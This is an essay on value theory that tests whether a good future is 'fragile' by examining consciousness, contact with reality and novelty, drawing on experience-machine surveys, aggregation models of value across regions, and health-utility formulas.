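### Nussbaum's refusal to trade

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things. They include bodily health, the use of the senses and imagination, affiliation with others, and play. She thinks every citizen is entitled to a threshold level of each, and that a government can't make up for a shortage of one by providing more of another.

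Nussbaum's claim is about what people are owed, which sets it apart from the last row of the table, in which every item is strictly necessary. An employer who owes a worker both wages and a safe workplace can't meet the second obligation by doubling the wages, but that doesn't make the wages worthless to someone who works in danger. If we read the ten capabilities as factors in a product, the life of a person with very poor health would have almost no value, however rich it was in friendship and thought. Nussbaum's refusal to trade one capability for another doesn't support that conclusion. It does count against using a plain weighted sum to guide policy, since in a sum a large enough gain anywhere can compensate for a loss anywhere else.

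### How much value has to come from the combination

Moore's principle requires only that the whole differ in value from the sum of its parts. Suppose two goods are worth 1 together and 0.4 each alone, and having neither is worth 0. The combination adds 0.2, so the goods form an organic unity and are complements, but losing one still leaves 40% of the value. For the loss of either good to destroy at least 99% of the value, each must be worth at most 0.01 alone, and the combination must add at least 0.98. Moore did think that a whole could be immensely more valuable than the sum of its parts, and his case of unseen beauty may be an example. But the claim that goods form an organic unity is consistent with an interaction of any size.

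With more than two goods, it also matters which ones combine. Ten goods might have no value singly, with all the value coming equally from their 45 pairs. Losing one good would then destroy the nine pairs that contain it, so 80% of the value would remain. If the valuable wholes were groups of three instead, 70% would remain. In general, when every group of m goods out of n is equally valuable and nothing else has value, losing one good leaves 1 − m/n of the total. For the loss of any one of ten goods to destroy at least 90% of the value, the groups must contain at least nine goods.

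A similar limit applies even if the groups aren't equally valuable. As long as no group has negative value, losing a good destroys the share of value that comes from groups containing it. If losing any one of four critical goods destroys at least 90% of the value, then the groups must contain an average of at least 3.6 of those goods, weighted by each group's value.

This condition is demanding, and philosophers' standard examples of organic unities mostly involve two parts, such as consciousness and beauty, or enjoyment and a worthwhile activity. One good can be critical if it belongs to nearly all such pairs, as consciousness might. Novelty would also have to be present in nearly every valuable whole, and neither Moore's case nor the hybrid theories give a reason to think it is. A person can love an old friend or enjoy a familiar piece of music without anything new happening.

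## Do consciousness, contact with reality and novelty work as necessary conditions?

Yudkowsky's three examples test the fragility claim more directly than organic unities do, because each removes one good (consciousness, contact with reality or novelty) from a future that is otherwise close to ideal. His claim is true only if at least two such losses would each, on its own, leave a future with no value or almost none.

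### Consciousness

Philosophers often test the value of consciousness by imagining zombies, creatures that resemble us as closely as possible but have no experiences. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* takes it as given that a zombie's life is never worth living and tries to explain why. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee argues that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, something that can be better or worse off. Lee defends this view against objections about death and about plants, which seem to have interests but no experiences.

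Experientialism, the view that only what affects someone's conscious experience can matter to their welfare, is stronger than the claim that only conscious beings have welfare. Suppose a woman's husband betrays her, and she never finds out or feels any effect. According to experientialism, the betrayal doesn't make her life worse. The weaker claim leaves open whether it does.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini distinguish three defences of the claim that welfare requires consciousness, which Veit lists in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* The first is that the claim follows from experientialism. The second is that each welfare good, such as pleasure or knowledge, involves consciousness. The third is that even if a being without consciousness could have some of these goods, they wouldn't benefit it, because it isn't a welfare subject.

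These defences have different implications for how goods combine. If every good involves consciousness, value can still be a plain sum, and losing consciousness destroys all value only because it removes every good at once. Hedonists, for example, count only pleasures, which are all experiences, so for them a world without consciousness contains nothing to add up. The last defence makes consciousness a separate factor that multiplies the other goods, so the zombie's discoveries are real but have no value. Two people can therefore agree that a zombie's life is worthless and disagree about whether consciousness multiplies other goods.

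Experientialism supports Yudkowsky's case about consciousness but contradicts his case about contact with reality, at least as far as welfare is concerned. It implies that an unconscious civilisation has no welfare, and that a life of imaginary discoveries is as good for someone as a life of real ones if the two feel the same. It also weakens his case about novelty if the mind never notices that it is repeating itself. To keep all three cases, he needs consciousness to be necessary for value while things outside experience also matter.

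Some philosophers doubt that everything of moral importance requires consciousness. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, argues that there could be beings whose autonomy we ought to respect even though they aren't welfare subjects. But a duty not to interfere with such beings doesn't imply that a universe full of them would be good. A more direct challenge comes from theories on which welfare consists in getting what one wants, since a being that could want things without being conscious might then have welfare.

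Philosophers also disagree about which kind of consciousness matters. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, agrees with David Chalmers that unconscious zombies lack moral status, or don't matter morally in their own right. Chalmers thinks that "Vulcans", who are conscious but have no capacity for feelings such as pleasure or distress, do have moral status, but Smithies disagrees. The necessary condition might therefore be the capacity for feelings, rather than consciousness in general. Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody savours the discoveries in his example fits either view, since his agent has no feelings or other experiences.

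A future in which nobody has any welfare might still have some other kind of value. Moore allowed that beauty might be worth a little even when nobody is conscious of it, and someone could think the same about discoveries. So a future without consciousness seems to have little or no value, except to those who think that beings without experiences can have full welfare, who could say that much of its value remains.

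In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky was unsure whether this case was possible, but he didn't suggest that an unconscious universe might be valuable. His uncertainty matters because if no mind could make genuine discoveries without being conscious, losing consciousness would remove discovery as well. The example would then no longer show one missing good making another worthless, since a sum could explain the loss of value equally well.

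### Contact with reality

Yudkowsky describes his second mind as having become its own experience machine. Robert Nozick introduced the machine in 1974 as an objection to hedonism about wellbeing. It can give you any experiences you like, such as those of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers Nozick's 1989 version, in which you enter for life and forget having done so. In the 1974 version people come out every two years, and some refused to enter because they thought coming out would be depressing.

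Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the 1974 version to 79 first-year university students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Philosophers answered similarly in the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, where 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would.

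But a refusal shows only that someone ranks life in the machine below the alternative. If an ordinary life is worth 1, she should refuse a machine life worth 0.9 as firmly as one worth 0. Nozick came closest to the judgment that it is worth 0 when he called plugging in a "kind of suicide", which suggests that life in the machine is no better than death. The philosopher Ben Bramble took the idea of suicide literally, arguing that the machine might replace your consciousness with a different one. Anyone who refuses for that reason is trying to stay alive, so the refusal is not evidence that contact with reality is valuable.

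In 2010 Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in an experience machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He described their real life differently in each version of the question, and about 24 students answered each one. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only three chose to leave. When it meant being a millionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. When they were told only that it was nothing like the life they knew, 59% wanted to stay. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

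Weijers tried to remove that bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half of his life in a machine and must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. The machine offers far more enjoyment. About 55% of roughly 80 students thought that he should choose it, 40 percentage points more than chose Nozick's machine. In the later slides *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12, less than a third of the total, to neutralising the status quo.

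In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself.

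| Choice | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or go to a real prison (De Brigard) | about 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or be a real millionaire (De Brigard) | about 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with far more enjoyment in the machine (Weijers) | about 80 | 55% |
| Boris, with equal enjoyment (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| Enter a far more enjoyable machine, alone (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
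| The same, with family and friends in their own machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

If contact with reality were necessary, no amount of enjoyment could give life in the experience machine any value. People who prefer the machine to a decent real life must reject this. De Brigard's prison version is weaker evidence, because life in prison might have negative value. Rowland suggests that many people hold what he calls "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism", the view that reality matters for its own sake but great pleasure matters more. On this view, life in the machine is worse than an equally pleasant real life but still has some value.

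But the experiments don't rule out a very large loss. Suppose the enjoyment in a machine life would be worth ten times as much as an ordinary life if it were real, and the machine life keeps a share r of that value. The machine is then the better choice whenever r is above 0.1, so someone who thinks that losing contact with reality destroys 85% of a life's value should still plug in. Weijers's participants read only that the machine was "vastly more enjoyable", so their answers don't give a figure for r. The answers from Rowland's participants show only that most people think r is below 1.

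A comparison with death would be more informative. Rowland stipulated that Boris would die if he chose neither life, but didn't ask how either life compared with dying. Someone who thinks the machine life is worth nothing should be indifferent between it and a painless death, at least if nobody else is affected. Probably few of the 73 would have been indifferent.

The last two rows of the table suggest that many people refuse to enter because of their ties to others. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when participants learned that everyone close to them had already entered a separate machine. These figures measure how many people would enter, not how much value they think they would lose, so they don't establish Weijers's conclusion that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. A small change in value could have persuaded many people who were nearly indifferent. The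 result still supports Basil Smith's suggestion that people have good reason to keep their relationships, so a preference for the status quo need not be irrational.

In Yudkowsky's future there is nobody outside the machine to go back to, so the version with the higher acceptance rate is closer to his example. But the participants were judging what would be best for themselves, while he was judging a whole future. His example also removes novelty and contact with reality at once. The mind feels that it is having incredibly novel experiences, but Yudkowsky says this feeling is false, so some of the dullness he complains of comes from repetition.

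People seem to tolerate a partial loss of contact with reality better than a total one. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of participants would accept the machine, while 53% would accept an experience pill. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it may test the value of appropriate feelings more than the value of contact with reality. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that ordinary judgments about whether someone is "doing well" or has a "good life" depend far more on the person's state of mind than on outside conditions. If those judgments are a good guide, a life can lose contact with reality and keep much of its value.

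### Novelty

The best-known philosophical argument about endless repetition is Bernard Williams's essay on the opera heroine Elena Makropulos, whose body has stayed at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her, and she is bored and detached. Williams concluded that any immortal human life would eventually become meaningless.

Williams's argument relies on what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or to be a loving partner. These give us a reason to go on living, whereas the desire for a good meal only matters if we will be alive anyway. He thought that someone who lived long enough would either acquire different categorical desires, and so no longer be the same person in the relevant sense, or lose interest in the ones she had.

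Mitchell-Yellin's *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* describes several replies. John Martin Fischer and others argue that some desires could sustain us indefinitely because their objects are repeatable or can never be fully attained. Connie Rosati and August Gorman think that whether an immortal would get bored depends on her psychology. Larry Temkin considers whether objective values could give us reasons to live regardless of what we want. Mitchell-Yellin thinks the main threat is that the things we value might disappear from the world, not that we might get too much of them. In PhilPeople's 2020 survey of philosophers, 45% of 1,113 respondents would choose immortality and 41% would not.

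Williams's argument does little to support Yudkowsky's claim that novelty is necessary for value. Makropulos's life goes badly because she is bored, but a mind without boredom would enjoy the last replay of an experience as much as the first. Novelty is necessary only if repetition destroys value even when nobody minds it.

Commenters on *In Praise of Boredom* disagreed about whether novelty is necessary. One thought that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that "boring" in the essay reflected Yudkowsky's tastes. Another replied that these people's lives probably vary more than they appear, and that they would find real sameness unbearable. A third saw nothing wrong with a future of pure bliss once we had met our obligations to others.

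The argument for counting every replay is that if an experience is good because of how it feels, a replay that feels exactly the same should be just as good. Pain is a more vivid example, since a thousand identical hours of agony seem far worse than one. Someone who thinks repeated pleasures add nothing must either say the same about repeated pains or explain the difference.

A defender of novelty can answer that we should judge the whole history. Nothing within the millionth replay distinguishes it from the first, so novelty must depend on what else has happened. One commenter similarly proposed assigning value to a sequence, such as eating strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday and bananas on Thursday, and not to each portion.

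On this view, value isn't additively separable over time, and identical moments are substitutes. Novelty and enjoyment can still be complements when the future is valued as a whole, because more variety makes additional enjoyable moments worth more.

How much value survives the loss of novelty depends on how much value replays have. Suppose a future has room for a million experiences, each worth 1 if they are all different. If replays add nothing, a million runs of the same experience are worth 1 in total, a millionth of the best total. If each run is worth 90% of the one before, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, a hundred-thousandth of the best. But if the value of a replay falls to 0.2 and stays there, the total is about 20% of the best, and if it never falls, the total equals the best.

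So even the strictest of these views doesn't make the repetitive future worthless, because the experience was good the first time. That future can still have only a tiny share of the alternative's value, because the alternative is so large. The share also shrinks as the future gets longer, unless the value of a replay stops falling before it reaches zero. It might stop because interest in a repeated pleasure recovers after a break, as noted at the start of the strawberry discussion.

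The length of the repeated experience also matters, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify it. A one-second loop has room for almost nothing, whereas a hundred-year loop could contain friendships, discoveries and a great deal of variety. A billion repetitions of a wonderful century might be a terrible waste of a galaxy, but they are much harder to call worthless than a billion repetitions of a single pleasant sensation.

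We also need to decide when two activities count as the same. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys each game as something new until it learns to watch its own code running and sees the same procedure evaluating positions and sorting moves in every game. He concludes that a change in the colour of some pixels is too small to count as novelty, but that using the same general method of reasoning is no reason for boredom, so we should look for novelty somewhere in between. This is sensible, but it means that whether there is "no novelty at all" depends on how we classify activities, while whether there is "no consciousness at all" doesn't seem to.

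### Would any capable agent seek novelty anyway?

A common objection is that novelty would never disappear, because learning new things helps with almost any goal. A capable agent would therefore explore even if it didn't value exploration for its own sake. The same argument applies to contact with reality, because an agent with false beliefs about its surroundings will usually fail to get what it wants. Even an agent that cared only about feeling successful would need accurate information to keep its power supply running.

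Yudkowsky replies that exploring as a means to another goal stops being worthwhile once further search brings too little improvement. In his example, a paperclip maximiser first devotes many resources to finding better ways to gather material and make paperclips. As the improvements get smaller, it shifts resources from thinking to production, always using the best method it has found so far.

Suppose a machine has a million periods ahead of it. In each period it can try a new activity, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or repeat the best activity it has found, which is worth b. A trial raises the best known value by (1 − b)²/2 on average, and the machine benefits from that gain in every later period. But it gives up b − ½ on average during the trial, because a new activity is worth ½ on average. With nearly all million periods left, further trials are worthwhile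 until b reaches about 0.999, which takes roughly a thousand trials. The machine then repeats itself for the remaining 99.9% of the time. If the future were a hundred times longer, it would make only about ten times as many trials, so the share of its time spent exploring would fall to about a tenth of what it was.

The reply depends on payoffs staying the same. A machine with rivals, or in changing surroundings, would have reason to keep exploring. Even in a stable world, a thousandth of an enormous future might contain more discoveries than human history has. But the machine would make only the discoveries that served its goal, and there might be nobody to enjoy them. The objection makes a complete loss of novelty less likely but doesn't rule out a very large one. It also doesn't show how bad that loss would be.

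### Which case supports the claim best?

Consciousness gives the fragility claim its best support, because many philosophers who disagree about what makes a life good agree that a life without experience is worth nothing to whoever lives it. Novelty gives weaker support. Losing it could remove nearly all the value of a long future, but only if the value of a replay keeps falling towards zero, and the replies to Williams give some reason to doubt that. Contact with reality gives the weakest support, since many people would give it up for enough enjoyment.

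Even the weaker evidence about contact with reality counts against a sum of non-negative terms. In such a sum, if losing consciousness alone removes all value, contact with reality must contribute nothing. So anyone who thinks that consciousness is a separate good, that losing it removes all value, and that a life in the machine is even slightly worse than a real one must reject the sum.

But they can still accept the mixed rule in which consciousness multiplies a weighted sum of everything else. Under that rule, only the loss of consciousness is fatal, whereas Yudkowsky claimed that several losses were. Of his other two examples, novelty is more likely than contact with reality to be another fatal loss, so his claim depends largely on whether a good experience is worth less the thousandth time, even to someone who enjoys it just as much.

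## Where the multiplication happens: within a life, across lives or over the whole future

A replay can be worth less than the original only if its value depends on what happened at other times. The value of consciousness doesn't seem to depend on what happens elsewhere, because an experience that somebody has today is no worse if a machine in another galaxy feels nothing. Consciousness and novelty could therefore both be indispensable even if consciousness multiplies within a single experience and novelty multiplies over a whole history. When a good is present in some places and missing from others, the level at which it multiplies determines how much value survives.

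### Two regions and two goods

Suppose the future has two regions of equal size, East and West, and two goods, A and B, each measured from 0 to 1. East has as much A as possible and no B, and West has the reverse. If we multiply the goods within each region and then average the results, the future scores (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0. If we instead average each good over both regions and then multiply the averages, it scores ½ × ½ = 0.25.

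If East instead has both goods and West has neither, the average level of each good is still ½, so the product of the averages is still 0.25. But East now scores 1 and West 0, so the average of the products rises to 0.5.

| East (A, B) | West (A, B) | Multiply within regions, then average | Average each good, then multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
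| ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The results are the same for a million regions if half are like East and half are like West. The arithmetic is the same as in the coin-flip test, with regions instead of chances. The top row corresponds to the split coin and the row below it to the matched coin.

A "region" could be a galaxy, a planet or one person's life. Hybrid theories of wellbeing multiply within a life, so on a radical version, a wise person who enjoys nothing and a blissful person who knows nothing both have worthless lives. Diversity has to be assessed across lives, because each of the happy, free clones in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example might have an excellent life considered alone. Their product model applies to the future as a whole and does not specify which of its factors belong inside each life.

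### What a share of the future is worth

Even a small share of the future would be enormous, which may seem reassuring. If people with our values controlled 1% of the universe, perhaps 1% of the possible value would survive, whatever happened elsewhere.

This is correct if value is the product of the goods within each region and the sum across regions. The 1% of regions that contain every good keep their full value, and paperclips in other regions don't reduce it. The number of indispensable goods makes no difference.

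But the share has to contain all the goods together. Suppose two agents divide the universe, and each values just one of our goods, so one fills its half with A and the other with B. Every region then contains something we value, but the total value is still zero. We would do better with a single agent that had all our values and controlled only a hundredth of the space.

If the goods multiply over the whole future, the ranking reverses. Suppose A and B draw on the same resources, so that their levels in any region add up to at most 1. The highest product of the averages is then ½ × ½ = 0.25, which the two specialised agents achieve. An agent with all our values and 1% of the regions can raise each average only to 0.005, for a product of 0.000025, a ten-thousandth of the maximum. With five goods, the same 1% share would achieve only one ten-billionth of the maximum.

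These tiny numbers depend on averaging over places that contain nothing of value. Averaging over lives would leave out galaxies with nobody in them, and using the geometric mean instead of the product would give 1% again. So a share of the resources can be worth far less than the same share of the value, exactly that share, or far more.

An agent with some concern for our values might not give them a proportionate share of resources. Suppose its value function is a weighted sum, with 0.99 on paperclips and 0.01 on our values, and a unit of each takes the same resources to produce. It will then spend everything on paperclips. If its value function is instead p^0.99 × h^0.01, where p and h are the resources that go to paperclips and to our values, it will spend exactly 1% on ours. In this example, a small weight produces a small share only because the agent treats paperclips and our values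 as complements.

### Trade and compromise

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether groups with different values could all get most of what they want by trading. In its most hopeful example, most people have ordinary moral views and would be content with a happy, free and peaceful civilisation in the Milky Way. A smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both groups get almost everything they want.

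This works because additional galaxies are worth very little to the majority. Groups can also gain from trade if they want different places or natural resources, or if they differ in patience or willingness to take risks. They can make all of these trades without agreeing about what is good.

Groups can also share the same resources. A hedonist and someone who cares only about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which *Convergence and Compromise* calls a "hybrid good". Suppose such beings could have 0.9 of the highest possible level of each. Dividing the universe evenly would give each party 0.5 of what they want, while sharing it would give each 0.9. The difference is bigger for a third person, who multiplies bliss by wisdom within each life. She would score the divided universe at 0 and the shared one at 0.81.

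Hybrids are least likely when both parties want as many copies as possible of one very specific thing. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. No act of worship could serve both gods, so Annie and Bob may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. If no hybrid is available, each party gets roughly the value its own resources can produce. People with uncommon values would then get only a small part of what they could have had.

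Threats can leave everyone involved worse off than if they had never met. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Even if few such threats are carried out, those few could destroy most of the future's value on views that give bad things more weight than good ones.

Trade also fails if power is so concentrated that nobody with the right values can take part, or if a majority bans something that only a minority values. How much value a ban destroys depends on how goods combine. If the banned good merely adds to the others, the minority's territory loses only the value of that good, but if each region needs the good to have any value at all, their territory becomes worthless however large it is.

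### Linear views and what goes into each parcel

On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, the most value a civilisation can produce is proportional to its resources. Such a view is additively separable at large enough scales, meaning that we can divide the future into parcels of matter, space and time, value each separately and add up the results.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a linear view makes a good future hard to achieve, even though a mistake in one parcel does no harm elsewhere. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, assuming that nobody used the other galaxies for extremely good ends. The resources also have to go to the right things. If one arrangement of matter produces more value per unit of resource than any other, the best future consists of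 that arrangement copied as many times as possible. The arrangement might be as big as a planet with a long history or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

How much we lose by choosing another arrangement depends on how the value of different uses is distributed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to be far better than almost all the rest. They mention a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence, because intensity isn't the same as value and few people can compare remembered experiences so precisely. They also argue more generally that future beings will have an astronomical number of options, and that it would be surprising if many of those options came close to the best.

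Additivity across parcels tells us nothing about how goods combine inside one. With three indispensable goods, a linear view could have the form

V = a₁b₁c₁ + a₂b₂c₂ + … + aₘbₘcₘ,

with one product for each of m parcels. The function is a sum over places and a product over goods. We therefore can't reject the fragility claim just because value adds up across galaxies or lives.

With this function, a mistake in a design that everyone copies is much more dangerous than mistakes that vary from place to place. Suppose each parcel has an independent 10% chance of lacking consciousness and is otherwise perfect. With billions of parcels, the future will almost certainly keep about 90% of its value. If every parcel instead follows one design, and that design has a 10% chance of leaving consciousness out, the expected value is still 90%, but there is a 10% chance of losing everything.

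Variety is hard to accommodate in a linear view, because any novelty we care about has to fit inside one parcel. Someone who cares about variety across the entire future can't divide that future into separable parcels.

### Bounded views and a small share of bad things

A linear view also implies that a tiny chance of filling the reachable universe with the best possible things could be better than a guaranteed utopia around one star. Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must have an upper limit.

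A bounded view might count only the difference humanity makes and place an upper limit on its value. For example, the value could be f(x) = x ÷ (1 + x), where x is the amount of good we produce, measured so that a utopia in one solar system counts as 1. That utopia would achieve half of the maximum value. A civilisation with enough resources for a million such utopias could waste 99% of those resources and still achieve f(10,000), or about 0.9999 of the maximum. But if every parcel lacks a good it needs to have any value, x is 0 and so is f(x).

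Bad things also have to enter the calculation somewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to include them, where G is the total amount of good and B the total amount of bad:

- Separate aggregation: V = f(G) − f(B).
- Joint aggregation: V = f(G − B), if the good outweighs the bad.

Suppose we can have either 10 units of good with 1 of bad, or 5 units of good with none. Under joint aggregation, the first option is better, with a value of f(10 − 1) = 0.90 compared with f(5) = 0.83. Under separate aggregation, it is worse, with a value of 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 compared with 0.83.

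The difference becomes extreme at large scales. A civilisation might fill the reachable universe with flourishing lives but contain a single solar system's worth of comparably bad ones. With separate aggregation, f(G) is almost 1 and f(B) is ½, so one bad solar system removes half of the value, and nine would remove 90%. If the badness of suffering has no limit, enough of it would outweigh any utopia.

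None of this involves multiplying goods. Separate aggregation adds one term for good and another for bad, and the proof that at most one loss can be fatal in a sum doesn't apply because the term for bad is negative. Additivity fails across places, since the first bad solar system lowers the total value by 0.50 and the next by only 0.17. A value function can therefore be separable across dimensions but not across regions, while the linear function above is separable across regions but not across goods.

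Joint aggregation avoids the extreme sensitivity, but it has the strange consequence that a tiny change can turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad, the future is worth 0, and adding one solar system of utopia raises its value to ½. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation more natural, and they conclude that few plausible views make a mostly great future easy to reach.

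These distinctions also affect the prospects for compromise. If some threats are carried out, Forethought thinks a mostly great future is likely only on bounded views that aggregate goods and bads jointly and don't give bads much extra weight. If threats can be prevented, it expects trade to fail only on linear views. This seems too optimistic for views that aggregate goods and bads separately, because cruelty and neglect could produce a solar system's worth of suffering without any threats.

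### Non-additive views in a large universe

A view could limit the value of the whole universe rather than the value of humanity's contribution. If the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, everything humanity does covers only a short stretch of the value curve, and a short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that such a view is linear for practical purposes.

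*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves related results about populations. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and the ones in this paper compare populations by their members' lifetime welfare. Total utilitarianism is additive across lives, but average utilitarianism isn't, because the effect of adding a person depends on how well off everyone else is.

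Suppose Z people exist whatever we do, with average welfare c, and we add n people with welfare w. The average changes by

n(w − c) ÷ (Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost constant, and each new person contributes about (w − c) ÷ Z regardless of how many others we add. Average utilitarianism then ranks our options almost exactly as an additive view would if it counted each life by how far its welfare exceeds c. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views on which extra lives have diminishing value and for several egalitarian views. The egalitarian views come to resemble prioritarianism, which gives more weight to improvements for the worse off before adding up lives.

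One view they consider does not become additive. It ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each rank. As the unaffected population grows, the weight of someone better off keeps falling relative to that of someone worse off, and the ratio never settles at a positive value.

The unaffected population may well be large enough for the results to matter. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) estimated that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Weighting them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 2 × 10¹³, which is still over a thousand times the present human population.

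They also calculated the effect on a choice between raising the average welfare of 10 billion people from 1 to 1.5 and raising the chance, initially 50%, that 10¹⁷ future people will exist with welfare 2. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism favours the second option only if it raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points. With 10¹³ other people whose average welfare is 0, an increase of 1 in 8,000 is enough. With 10²⁰, the required increase falls to 1 in 40 million, almost exactly what the corresponding additive view requires.

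The theorems concern how to combine the welfare of different people, and they take each person's welfare as given. Welfare could itself be enjoyment multiplied by worthwhile activity, so value can be nearly additive across lives even if the welfare in each life falls to zero when one good is missing.

Similar arithmetic applies to goods that multiply over the whole universe. Suppose there are N regions besides ours, with A and B both averaging ½, and value is the product of the two universal averages. If a and b are the levels in our region, the part of the total that depends on us is proportional to

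½N(a + b) + ab.

When N is 0, our contribution is just the product ab, so losing A destroys all of it. With one other region, losing A leaves a quarter of our contribution. With a thousand others, it leaves almost exactly half, as in a plain sum. So even a strict product over the whole universe wouldn't make our future fragile if others elsewhere had plenty of both goods.

One way to resist these conclusions is to ignore everything we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better. They also show that two people with the same non-additive theory can then work against each other only because they act at different times and so ignore different populations.

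Multiplying goods across the whole universe has a result that is hard to accept in the case of consciousness. Suppose the rest of the universe contains many conscious animals but almost no discoveries. If value were average consciousness times average discovery, discoveries made by unconscious machines in our region could be worth nearly as much as ours, because the animals would supply the consciousness. Anyone who thinks discoveries need somebody to enjoy them must want both goods in the same lives. Consciousness therefore has to be multiplied locally, and a region that has every good keeps its value whatever other regions lack.

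## What people's choices between gambles show

People have no experience of choosing between futures for a galaxy, but they can be asked how goods combine within a single life. Health economists have studied this in detail because they need a single number for the quality of life of someone with several health problems at once. They get it by asking people about the same kind of gamble that defines the value of a future, with death in place of extinction.

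### The Health Utilities Index

George Torrance, David Feeny and colleagues at McMaster University developed the Health Utilities Index, a questionnaire and scoring formula for comparing the benefits of medical treatments. Its Mark 3 version describes health on eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. Each attribute has five or six levels, which gives 972,000 combinations. The developers asked people about a small number of these and used a multiplicative formula of Keeney's type to score the rest.

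Feeny, Furlong and Torrance (2018), in *What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?*, describe the interviews, which involved a random sample of 504 English-speaking residents of Hamilton, Ontario. Each person first placed 14 to 18 health states on a "feeling thermometer" that ran from least to most desirable. For four to nine of these states, the interviewer then offered a choice between living in the state for the rest of one's life and taking a gamble. The gamble gave a chance p of perfect health and a chance 1 − p of a very bad outcome, either death or the state with all eight attributes at their worst. The interviewer varied p until the person found the two options equally good.

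SCIRE Project's *Health Utilities Index-Mark III (HUI-Mark III)* (2025), a guide for clinicians, gives the resulting formula:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371.

Death has a utility of 0 and perfect health a utility of 1. Each b equals 1 when its attribute is unimpaired and falls as impairment worsens. The lowest value for cognition is 0.42, so a life with the worst cognition but otherwise perfect health has a utility of 1.371 × 0.42 − 0.371, or about 0.20.

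Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in Japan with 1,043 people from five cities, whom a research company recruited by snowball sampling (through earlier participants' contacts). Their paper, *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions*, gives the formula u = 1.003 × (b₁ × … × b₈) − 0.003, which is very nearly a pure product. The table applies both formulas to a life with one attribute at its worst and the other seven perfect.

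| Attribute at its worst | Utility, Canada | Utility, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Emotion | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Pain | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Dexterity | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Ambulation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Vision | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Hearing | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Speech | 0.56 | 0.46 |

These losses are large, but none alone makes a life as bad as death. The most damaging one leaves about a fifth of the value of perfect health in the Canadian formula and over a third in the Japanese one. Two losses together can be worse than death. The worst levels of cognition and emotion combine to give −0.11 in the Canadian formula, although they give 0.14 in the Japanese one.

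### Complements, but far from indispensable

The attributes are complements on this scale. In the Canadian formula, raising emotion from its worst level to its best adds 0.74 to the utility of an otherwise healthy person, but only 0.31 if cognition is at its worst. *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions* explains the intuition behind multiplying, which is that each new illness reduces health by a proportion of its previous level. An illness that leaves a healthy person with 90% of full health leaves someone already at 50% with 45%.

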